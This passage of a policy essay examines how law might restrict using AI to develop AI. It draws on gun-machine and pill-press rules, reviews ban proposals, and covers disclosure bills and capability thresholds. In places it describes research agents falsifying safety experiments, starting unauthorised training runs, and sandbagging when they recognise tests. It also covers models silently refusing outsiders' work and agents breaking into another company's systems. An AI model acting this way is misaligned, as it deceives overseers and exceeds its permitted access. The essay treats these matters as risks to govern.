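California has a separate rule on marketing, which FindLaw reproduces. A court presumes that a seller broke the law if the seller promoted a machine's usefulness for making guns and then sold it without checking whether the buyer could lawfully use it that way. The presumption applies whatever else the machine can do, though the seller can try to rebut it. Civil penalties reach $25,000 for each violation. Since January 2026, sellers of gun-making machines have also had to check buyers' identity, warn them that unlicensed manufacture is generally a crime and get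 them to acknowledge the warning, according to the California Department of Justice's *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns, Firearm Manufacturing* (2025). The same legislation made it a crime to knowingly help someone manufacture firearms unlawfully.

### Printers that check every job

Two states have gone further and would require ordinary machines to block illegal work. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first such law in May 2026 as part of the state budget. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must not start a job until software has checked that the file wouldn't produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer includes machines that cut material away, such as milling machines. The state may keep a library of gun designs to help companies develop the software. A working group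 has a year to recommend standards, but if it finds the technology infeasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules. The requirement won't begin before 2029.

California's version became law on 26 September 2026, after legislators had weakened it considerably. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that earlier drafts would have created an official list of compliant printers and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the requirements depend on ASTM International, a private standards body. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the state has two years to issue its own requirements, and a ban on selling printers that don't meet them starts a year after that. If there is no such standard by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one.

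Washington State's printer-blocking bill failed in March 2026. That month the governor signed a different bill about making guns with 3D printers and milling machines. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* describes the signed bill as focused on intent and harmless to normal users.

Legislators had reason to hesitate. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports the New York law but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Others worry that printers will block harmless objects too. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, reports that an S-shaped wall hook can resemble a part that turns a rifle into a machine gun. A company that sells shape-matching software replied that the technology is mature.

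A similar filter would be harder to make work in a coding assistant. Software can compare a gun part's shape with a library, but the training program for a prohibited model may be identical to the one for a legal model, except for the numbers that set the model's size and the length of the run.

### Pill presses

Drug dealers use pill presses to make fentanyl tablets that look like prescription medicine, and vitamin companies also use these machines. The presses are legal under federal law, but the seller must identify the buyer, keep a record of each sale for two years and report it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). For domestic sales, the seller must file a written report within 15 days of shipment. Importers must report at least 15 days before the machine arrives.

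A buyer needs no licence to own a press, and a domestic sale doesn't need the DEA's approval, although the reporting requirement is often described as registration. The reports give investigators a list of buyers to compare with other evidence. The requirement also makes it riskier for an online marketplace to allow sales without checking buyers. In January 2024 eBay agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $59 million to settle federal claims that it had let through thousands of sales of pill presses and similar machines without the required checks, records and reports.

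It is a separate crime to supply a press, or any other equipment that someone may use to make illegal drugs, "knowing, intending, or having reasonable cause to believe" that they will do so. A supplier who has reason to suspect the buyer can therefore be guilty without wanting the drugs made. Combining this offence with record-keeping suits dual-use equipment well, because the record-keeping applies only to a few kinds of machine and the offence covers everything else.

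### When does a supplier become an accomplice?

Where no special statute applies, prosecutors can charge a supplier with aiding and abetting. The supplier must take some action that helps the crime and intend the crime to succeed, so supplying something useful to a criminal is not enough on its own.

Mexico tested the limits of this rule by suing seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers had smuggled to its drug cartels. A 2005 federal law protects gun companies from most suits over crimes committed with their products, but not if the companies themselves knowingly break gun laws. To use this exception, Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by dealers. It claimed that they kept selling through dealers they knew supplied traffickers, failed to impose stricter rules on dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

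In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to control, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies helped with, and treating a few bad dealers like all the others showed indifference at most. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports that Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, objected that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that a company could still lose if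 the plaintiff had better evidence.

Two older conspiracy cases suggest what counts as better evidence. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court cleared merchants who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could need, and encouraged large orders with discounts. The Court distinguished the two cases partly because morphine was already restricted and sugar was not. A seller that ignores a suspicious order for a restricted product finds it much harder to claim innocence. Putting a tool on an official list can therefore help prosecutors even if selling it remains legal.

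### The tests applied to AI tools

| Test | What the authorities must show | Examples | Who usually escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary design | The tool's main purpose or function is the forbidden one | Devices that break copy protection; California's gun-making mills | Makers of tools with many ordinary uses |
| Marketing | The seller promoted the forbidden use | *Grokster*; California's presumption about gun-making machines | Sellers that advertise only lawful uses |
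| Knowledge | The supplier knew or had good reason to believe what the buyer would do; for aiding and abetting, it also intended to help | The pill-press offence; *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* | Suppliers that know only that some customers break the law |
| Registration | The seller failed to identify the buyer, keep records or report the sale | Pill presses | Buyers with a believable story, and people who build their own tools |

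The first example is a general coding assistant, sold without any mention of AI research. It easily passes the *Sony* test, and its primary function is clearly not building prohibited systems. Design tests cover everything a tool can do for all its users. If ten million people use the assistant and 2,000 of them work at laboratories trying to build a banned system, those 2,000 are only 0.02% of users. The tool therefore looks almost entirely harmless, even if they cause nearly all the danger. The more general a tool is, the stronger its defence, which is a problem for a ban on the triad because the ban treats generality as one of the signs of danger.

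A marketing test wouldn't cover the assistant either, and a knowledge test would apply only once the provider learned something about a particular customer. A legislature could require providers to report sales, but investigators would learn much less from a list of ten million subscribers than from a list of people who bought pill presses. Reporting would be more useful for unusual purchases, such as when a customer pays to run thousands of copies of the assistant at once.

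A product advertised for training frontier models has a clear primary function, but that function may be legal. Breaking a DVD's encryption was itself illegal, whereas many frontier models would stay below Aguirre's caps or lack one of the three properties. A court would need evidence that the seller was promoting the product for training banned models. If the law capped training at 10^27 FLOP, an advertisement that promised smooth runs at 10^28 would be strong evidence of inducement. But a cautious company would soon remove that number, and the word "frontier" alone would prove little.

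California's presumption about gun-making machines offers a way around this. Under a similar rule, a seller that promoted a tool for very large training runs would have to check that the buyer had permission for such a run. The check works for guns because the state licenses manufacturers. Aguirre's scheme would likewise require developers to get approval before training a triad system, so a toolmaker could ask buyers for proof of that approval.

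The result is least certain when someone has told a provider about a customer's prohibited project. *Cox* suggests that the provider could continue its ordinary service without copyright-style liability, because knowing about the project doesn't show that the provider wants it to succeed. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* says the ruling may affect generative AI services. The pill-press offence would lead to the opposite result if the accusation were credible, because the provider would then have reasonable cause to believe that the customer was breaking the law. A catch-all rule like those in export law would also lead to the opposite result.

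Under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, the provider's liability would depend largely on what it did next. Leaving a standard subscription open resembles the passive conduct in *Smith & Wesson*, although here the provider would know which customer was involved. If it sent engineers to fix the customer's training run, or offered a discount on a much larger contract, the case would look more like *Direct Sales*. Aiding and abetting also requires that somebody commit the underlying crime. If that crime is completing a banned system, prosecutors might have to wait until the dangerous system exists, unless the law also punishes attempts or preparation.

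*Cox* interpreted copyright law, so Congress could still write a stricter rule for AI. A sensible rule would treat an official notice differently from an ordinary complaint. A provider can't easily judge whether a rival's accusation is true, and if any complaint could make it liable, it would have a strong incentive to cut off innocent customers. It would be much fairer to impose a duty to stop once a regulator has examined the project and issued a notice.

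These rules for suppliers would do little against a laboratory that uses its own assistant, but the first clause of California's milling-machine law suggests another approach. It forbids anyone except a licensed manufacturer to *use* a computer-controlled mill or 3D printer to make a firearm. Prosecutors don't have to show what the machine was designed for, how anyone advertised it or what its seller knew. The clause treats the Coast Runner and an ordinary workshop mill alike, and both remain legal for making screws.

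## Should using AI to develop AI be banned outright?

A legislature could copy the clause in California's law that forbids unlicensed people to make firearms on any computer-controlled mill. The AI version would ban using AI systems to develop other AI systems, regardless of who made the tool or how the seller advertised it. This use restriction would forbid a purpose but leave the tool legal. It would cover a laboratory that uses its own AI assistant, a case that rules for suppliers mostly miss.

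The case for the ban rests on four premises:

- A rule about finished systems comes too late.
- AI tools contribute enough to a prohibited system to be worth restricting.
- A law can define the forbidden use.
- The cost is bearable.

Anyone who rejects one of these has a reason to prefer a narrower rule, or none.

### What the proposals would forbid

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, included the ban in *A Narrow Path*, its 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the group's founder argues that the rest of the plan can't work without the ban, because AI systems that can improve themselves or one another can easily get past any other legal limit.

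The ban applies to "found systems", such as neural networks, whose weights are found through mathematical optimisation rather than written line by line by programmers. Even the developers don't fully understand the result. Under the plan, nobody may use one found system to improve another. People may still improve AI themselves, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten code.

Miotti's clearest example of what the plan forbids is GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5. A laboratory could still use AI to transcribe its meetings, and a chip company could still use AI to design chips. The podcast's host asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses a language model to write code for OpenAI's own systems. Miotti placed that case on a spectrum, with the danger increasing as the company delegates more of the work to AI. He would leave edge cases to the courts.

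ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposes a similar ban to the US government. It recommends a regulator that would license training above 10^25 FLOP and enforce several prohibitions even on smaller models. One prohibits AI from building or improving other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" makes these systems the main target without limiting the ban to them, so the wording is broader than the plan's. Because the ban applies at any size, it would also cover the small optimiser that hardly affects a count of computation.

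Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed a milder rule in 2024, which they called a "red line". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a requirement that AI not be able to improve itself or another AI system unless a person explicitly approves and helps. Because the rule requires help as well as approval, a person has to take part in the work. A passive coding assistant would stay legal. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who authorises a month of automated experiments has given explicit approval, and so has a researcher who checks every one. Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards instead of a ban.

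The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, would go furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit both training and research. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Developers could continue training an existing model up to 10^23 FLOP.

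The treaty then restricts research that could make these limits useless, whether people or machines do it. Restricted research includes:

- better training methods for general-purpose systems, if they would significantly advance capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- ways to train outside monitored facilities or get around the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
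- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each activity as "controlled", meaning that governments must monitor it, or "banned". Governments would not be allowed to assist banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it, or by "providing controlled tools or chips". Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

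The treaty restricts some work that *A Narrow Path* allows. *A Narrow Path* would let a company use AI to design a better AI chip, but the treaty restricts that research even if an engineer does it without AI. *A Narrow Path* would also let a researcher find a 4x compute multiplier without AI, while the treaty might ban that work.

### Does a rule about the finished system come too late?

Some of the danger arises before anyone has built a prohibited system. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents doing research inside a company could falsify safety experiments, hide dangerous material in training data or start unauthorised training runs. When they wrote, government institutes tested models only before external release and could not track those that companies used internally.

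A study's co-author writes in Common Dreams that 20 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies to keep systems that can automate AI research for their own use. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a product would miss those systems.

But a rule about finished systems can apply before release. Aguirre would require approval before anyone trains a triad system, and a compute cap forbids the training run itself. If regulators can enforce those rules, a laboratory may use its tools to prepare a prohibited system but never get to train it.

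The reply is that better algorithms weaken the cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and another that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold saving. Their treaty would let people keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. After three years at the threefold rate, one chip could do what once took 27, so inspectors would have to monitor individual machines. *Why a research ban?*, on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warns that controls would become more burdensome and fail sooner if ordinary consumer hardware could train powerful AI.

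This is a good argument for limiting research, but it supports MIRI's treaty better than ControlAI's ban, because people would keep finding multipliers without AI tools, only more slowly. A ban on AI-assisted research therefore allows more time for a rule about finished systems but can't replace it.

Scher and colleagues also favor acting early because a treaty will need more invasive inspection once an AI system can automate much of AI development. It will then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to require this. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development. If that estimate is even roughly right, a treaty that mainly controls training is already less adequate than its drafters hoped.

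### Do the tools contribute enough?

AI's measured contributions to AI development range from AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time to METR's tentative estimate for Anthropic, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If that estimate is right and a ban removed the whole effect, progress that now takes a year would take nearly 22 months. At the low end of METR's range, where all causes combined speed up progress by a factor of only 1.1, it would take little more than 13 months.

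In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the American think tank Institute for Progress, doubt that the evidence justifies such a strong response. They accept that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They are also unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the downsides.

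Supporters of a ban can reply that the help available today matters less than what the next few generations of tools may provide. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so the limits have to leave a margin. A ban would also be easier to introduce before companies reorganise their work around automated research. But it would require companies to give up useful tools immediately to avoid an acceleration that may turn out to be modest.

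Some AI tools could speed up AI development much more than others. Agents that run whole research projects, and programs that search for compute multipliers, could make a large difference, while an assistant that completes a line of code saves a programmer a few seconds. A blanket ban would treat these tools alike unless the law included a qualifier like Miotti's "considerably" and that qualifier could be defined.

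### Can a law define the use?

When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, one critic argued online that the rule against AI improving AI was not worth including, because it added little protection that the plan's other rules didn't already provide and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The plan's authors replied that they had limited the rule to found systems, which left most harmless software alone and, they said, greatly reduced the burden. The rejoinder was that the rule would still be fairly onerous, because developers find the weights of nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, by mathematical optimisation.

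The rejoinder is right that the definition excludes little of what people now call AI. But the rule doesn't ban ChatGPT. An accountant could still use it for tax returns, and a programmer could use it to write a game. How much the rule restricts people depends mostly on what counts as "improving" or "developing" another system, which the definition of a found system doesn't specify.

The entries apply the wording of the three proposals to five common activities to show how differently the proposals would work. One activity involves a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine.

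| Activity | *A Narrow Path* | Scientists' red line | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten compiler prepares a training program | Allowed | Allowed, since the compiler is not AI | Allowed, unless it brings a dramatic saving in general-purpose training |
| A handwritten program tries thousands of training settings | Allowed | Allowed if a person approves and takes part | Depends on the computation and the methods |
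| A language model writes training text for its successor | Forbidden | Allowed if a person approves and takes part | Up to 10^22 FLOP, free of monitoring; up to 10^24, only with approved techniques |
| An assistant finds a bug in a training program | Forbidden if the help is considerable | Allowed if a programmer makes the correction | Allowed if the training is allowed |
| One model grades another's answers in safety training | Probably forbidden | Allowed if a person approves and takes part | Allowed if the training is allowed and the method does not advance general capability |

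Even the simplest entries have complications. Some compilers contain a small trained network that chooses between ways of speeding up a program, which makes part of the compiler a found system. Automatic tuning raises the same problem more often, because the better tuning programs fit a statistical model to the results so far to predict which settings to try next. That model also comes from mathematical optimisation, and so does the straight line that a laboratory may fit to the test scores of small networks to forecast how a large one will perform.

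The law would need a minimum size so that it didn't ban fitting a straight line to data. It could, for example, exempt any found system trained with less than 10^20 FLOP, about three days of computing on one H100 chip. That would leave out ordinary statistics but still cover an optimiser trained with 10^22 FLOP. Developers would then have a reason to make their search tools as small as they could.

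Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI system generates, would also be hard to ban, even though the older model's text directly shapes the new one. The web is already full of AI-written text, so a developer who collects web pages will train on some of it without meaning to. The law could exempt text that a developer merely collects, but it would then have to stop a company from publishing its own model's output and collecting it later. AI filters that select good web pages would be hard to ban because they have other uses. A hospital preparing medical articles for a small diagnostic model might use the same filter as a frontier laboratory.

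A programmer who asks an AI tool for help with debugging can't tell in advance whether the help will be "considerable". If the tool finds a misplaced minus sign, the correction may save a three-month training run or make no difference. A law that banned AI assistance with certain tasks, such as writing the training code for large general models, would be clearer, but it would also ban trivial help.

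A carelessly defined ban would also affect industries far from AI research. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes limits on AI that can change its own behaviour without human involvement, and especially a moratorium on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Its author thinks this might make people perhaps 20% safer, but admits that developers could combine two permitted systems into a forbidden one. A commenter points out that factories have used neural networks in self-correcting control systems since the mid-1990s. Self-driving cars and advanced heating systems also adjust themselves from feedback. Engineers already limit how far and how fast the factory systems can adapt, and similar limits may be enough to make heating systems safe.

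The best way to keep a ban from covering too much is probably to define the system under development as well as the tool. A law could forbid people to use found systems to develop general-purpose models above a certain size, and leave factory controllers and X-ray programs alone. This would cover the central cases clearly, but a laboratory could still perfect a training method on a narrow model and transfer it to a general one. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent this by restricting any research that would "materially advance" superintelligence, but officials would then need a lot of discretion to judge what unfinished research might lead to.

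### Could the models refuse the work themselves?

Some people who worry about superintelligence want AI models to refuse capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable), including work on improving themselves. A hosted model receives each request and could decline it before doing any harm, so no inspector would need to visit the laboratory.

The model would face the same problems of definition as a court, but with less information, and a customer could split a revealing project into harmless-looking questions. A company that wanted to use its own model for capabilities research could also train the refusal out of it, as could anyone who had downloaded the weights. Even one supporter of refusal doubts that it would achieve much with models too weak to do the research alone, because people would carry on without them.

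Advanced AI systems might choose not to improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that a system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved version. Salib mostly takes the familiar arguments for why people should fear superintelligence and applies them to AI systems. Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume and that regulators should concentrate on other AI risks.

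If Salib is right, an AI system is less likely to start runaway self-improvement on its own initiative. That gives little reassurance about a narrow chip optimiser or a passive assistant, because neither acts on its own initiative anyway. A laboratory that wanted a successor could also look for a model that would help. And a system as good as the best human researchers might find ways to become more capable while keeping its goals, which would give it less reason to hold back.

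Anthropic announced new measures related to refusal in the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document that describes the models' abilities and safeguards. It did so because recent models could accelerate their own development. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) links to a post by Jonathon Ready that raises one concern in its headline, "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Willison also quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who accused the company of planning to sabotage others who try to use AI to develop AI. Howard argues that if a company with the best model wants a slowdown, it should stop its own staff from using that model.

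Howard identifies the main weakness of relying on models' refusals instead of law. If a model refuses only outsiders, its developer keeps the tool for itself and gains an advantage over everyone else. Silent restrictions can also mislead researchers, possibly including those working on safety. If they don't know that a model's help is restricted, they may blame their own idea when an experiment fails.

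### Is the cost bearable?

The harm to safety research is the hardest to avoid, because safety researchers use many of the same tools as everyone else. Clymer and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, a training method in which models evaluate other AI systems. Read literally, a ban on AI improving AI would cover this method even when it is used to make a model less harmful. Chan, Winter and colleagues also report that AI agents have found better solutions than human experts to at least one safety problem.

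An exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents, but it also makes the model more useful. A program that finds errors in a safety experiment can also find them in an ordinary training run. If the exemption depended on what a laboratory called its project, laboratories would soon label much of their other work as safety research.

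Scher and colleagues accept that automated safety research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the safety problem quickly, more capable systems would be more dangerous, and researchers might have no good reason to trust either. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that falsify safety results. Automation may also favour capabilities over safety because gains in capability are easier to measure.

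How much a ban would harm safety research depends on what else it stops. MIRI's treaty would also largely stop training and capabilities research, so safety researchers could work without AI for years, perhaps decades. A ban that covers only AI-assisted work would take away some of safety researchers' best tools while other people went on making models more capable. That is a strong reason to combine such a ban with a compute cap, or to let safety researchers use AI under supervision.

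Companies and countries would also fear losing ground to rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI developers increasingly think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By that estimate, a national ban would sacrifice most of the country's lead for a short delay. A ban would be much more attractive if China adopted the same rule and each side could check that the other obeyed it.

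The objection that a ban would be too unpopular has weakened since 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. These are people whose daily work a ban would disrupt. But they asked for the means to slow down later, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, not for an immediate slowdown, let alone a ban.

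Enforcing a ban could also give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues admit that rulers could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Miotti compares the restrictions to the ban on building nuclear weapons in a back garden. The comparison justifies some limits on private freedom, but millions of programmers use AI, while very few people need enriched uranium at work. A narrow ban on developing large general models would fit the comparison much better than a broad ban on AI that improves AI.

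Howard opposes slowing down at all and wants to open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible". His argument has some merit if a few companies would otherwise keep automated research to themselves, as most of the 25 researchers in the interview study expected. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. They still urge caution, because a leaked system that can improve itself could become more dangerous long after the leak. Wide access would also be very hard to reverse if Howard is wrong.

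Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society, but think that how fast people and organisations adapt will matter more than how fast models improve. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. They call for institutional reform, and they regard making society more resilient as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

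On this view, a ban on using AI to develop AI would misdirect political effort, because faster AI research doesn't immediately speed up hospitals, courts or factories, so governments have time to prepare. Epoch AI's test, in which agents failed to match a human research method, is consistent with the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. But AI research has unusually many tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a kernel faster or lowering a model's loss, so automation may go further there than in most professions.

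Scher and colleagues also doubt that resilience is enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. The slow pace at which institutions adopt AI offers little protection in such cases. A company may need years to reorganise its work around a new model, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them.

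## What could a regulator require short of a ban?

A ban on using AI to develop AI would block trivial help as well as dangerous help, and take tools away from safety researchers. A regulator could avoid much of this by allowing the use with conditions. The lightest condition is to make companies disclose how much AI contributes to their research. Heavier options are capability tests, thresholds that trigger new duties, waiting periods and licences. Some of these requirements would apply to narrow tools, such as a small optimiser that finds a large compute multiplier, while others would apply only to frontier models.

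### Disclosure

Governments know little about how much research AI does inside the leading laboratories. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but unevenly.

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want to fill part of this gap. In late August 2026 they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), H.R. 10180, which then went to committee. The bill works through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.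 The bill would forbid the institute's director to sign such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to develop the model under test. The director could ask, for example, for:

- a figure on this that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how far the company used AI without human review
- the method behind that estimate

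The model under test has to be a frontier system, but the disclosure covers any AI system that helped develop it, so a developer would also have to describe its narrow optimisers if the director asked. The suggested estimate would reveal little about them, though, because it counts only work done without human review. If an optimiser found one excellent training method and a researcher reviewed and adopted it, the estimate would leave that contribution out.

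The timing is a larger weakness. A company must disclose only when CAISI evaluates a model before deployment, and it may never submit a model that it keeps for its own research. The sponsors' announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides), warns that the public does not always see the largest laboratories' most advanced systems.

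Developers that disliked the questions could also decline the whole agreement, and CAISI would then lose the test as well as the figures. MeriTalk reports that Harrigan's office said evaluations would remain voluntary and the bill would create no new mandates. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a similar objection to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up.

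The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, mandate incident reporting, and protect whistleblowers. It also proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. Such disclosure places no burden on ordinary users, but companies would spend some staff time on it and risk leaks of commercial secrets. To limit that risk, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

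### Which figures to ask for

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend reading them together, because none tracks AI R&D automation perfectly. Three of the metrics illustrate mistakes a regulator could make.

The first is how well AI systems perform on AI research tasks. A model can score too well if the answers leaked into its training data. Even without a leak, a score shows that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Results also depend on the task. IFP cites an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. In Epoch AI's test, agents fell far short of a method that people had invented. A regulator who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the state of automation.

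Another metric is computation's share of research spending. If agents replace staff, a company spends more on computation and less on salaries, so the share rises. But it also rises when chips become more expensive. Suppose a laboratory spends $8 billion on computation and $2 billion on people, a share of 80%. If its computation costs rise by a quarter, the share rises to 83% even though AI does no more of the work. The finer breakdown that Chan, Winter and colleagues want would avoid most of this confusion. It separates spending on people, on computation for experiments and on computation for running AI systems as researchers.

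A third metric is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given score. It is the most useful for enforcing a compute cap because it counts gains from any source, so it would reveal a 4x multiplier even if the tool that found it was tiny. However, it can't show whether AI or a person found the multiplier, and it depends on the size of the models compared. A regulator could use it to decide when to lower the cap, but would need other evidence to attribute a multiplier to a tool.

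### Capability testing

H.R. 10180 would also require CAISI to test whether each frontier model it evaluates can do AI research autonomously. Such a test might resemble Epoch AI's.

A test of autonomy reveals little about how much a passive assistant would help a skilled researcher. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest measuring that help by comparing how people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI perform on the same tasks. These trials are expensive because testers have to recruit experts, and the results are hard to compare from year to year because the experts differ. A narrow optimiser would probably not be tested under the bill, since the director decides which systems count as frontier systems.

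Testers also have to bring out everything a model can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, so a model might perform worse in a test than in ordinary work. A company that benefits from a low score may also not try hard to raise it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only seven of twelve company safety frameworks included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

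For ordinary users, the cost of testing is that new models may arrive later. They can keep using the old ones in the meantime.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

A test result has an effect only if a rule attaches a consequence to it. Clymer and colleagues developed two thresholds for automated AI research, and two recommendations for each, at a workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government.

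A laboratory reaches the first threshold when AI agents do most of its research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where losing the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers would. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe. They should also have tools that detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

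METR estimates that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.8. If so, removing AI would cut the pace to 1/1.8, or 56%, of its current level, a loss of 44%. Dismissing half the researchers would probably also cut the pace by less than half, because the remaining ones would share the same computing power. Anthropic may therefore be near the first threshold or already past it. At the low end of METR's range, however, removing AI would cut the pace by less than a tenth, and Anthropic would still be far from the threshold.

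AI agents cross the second threshold when they can quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before agents cross this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their governments rapidly about any catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

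Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a duty that began only when a company crossed a threshold would come too late. A legislature could instead treat the thresholds as deadlines and require companies to show progress before reaching them.

Several companies have set thresholds of their own. METR's survey lists AI research among the dangers covered by six of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding company Magic. The wording of the three largest laboratories differed considerably:

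- Anthropic set a lower threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.
- OpenAI's "high" level was a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Its "critical" level was fully automated AI research, one sign of which would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
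- Google DeepMind asked whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company generally has to protect the model's weights better and add safeguards before release. OpenAI's critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development.

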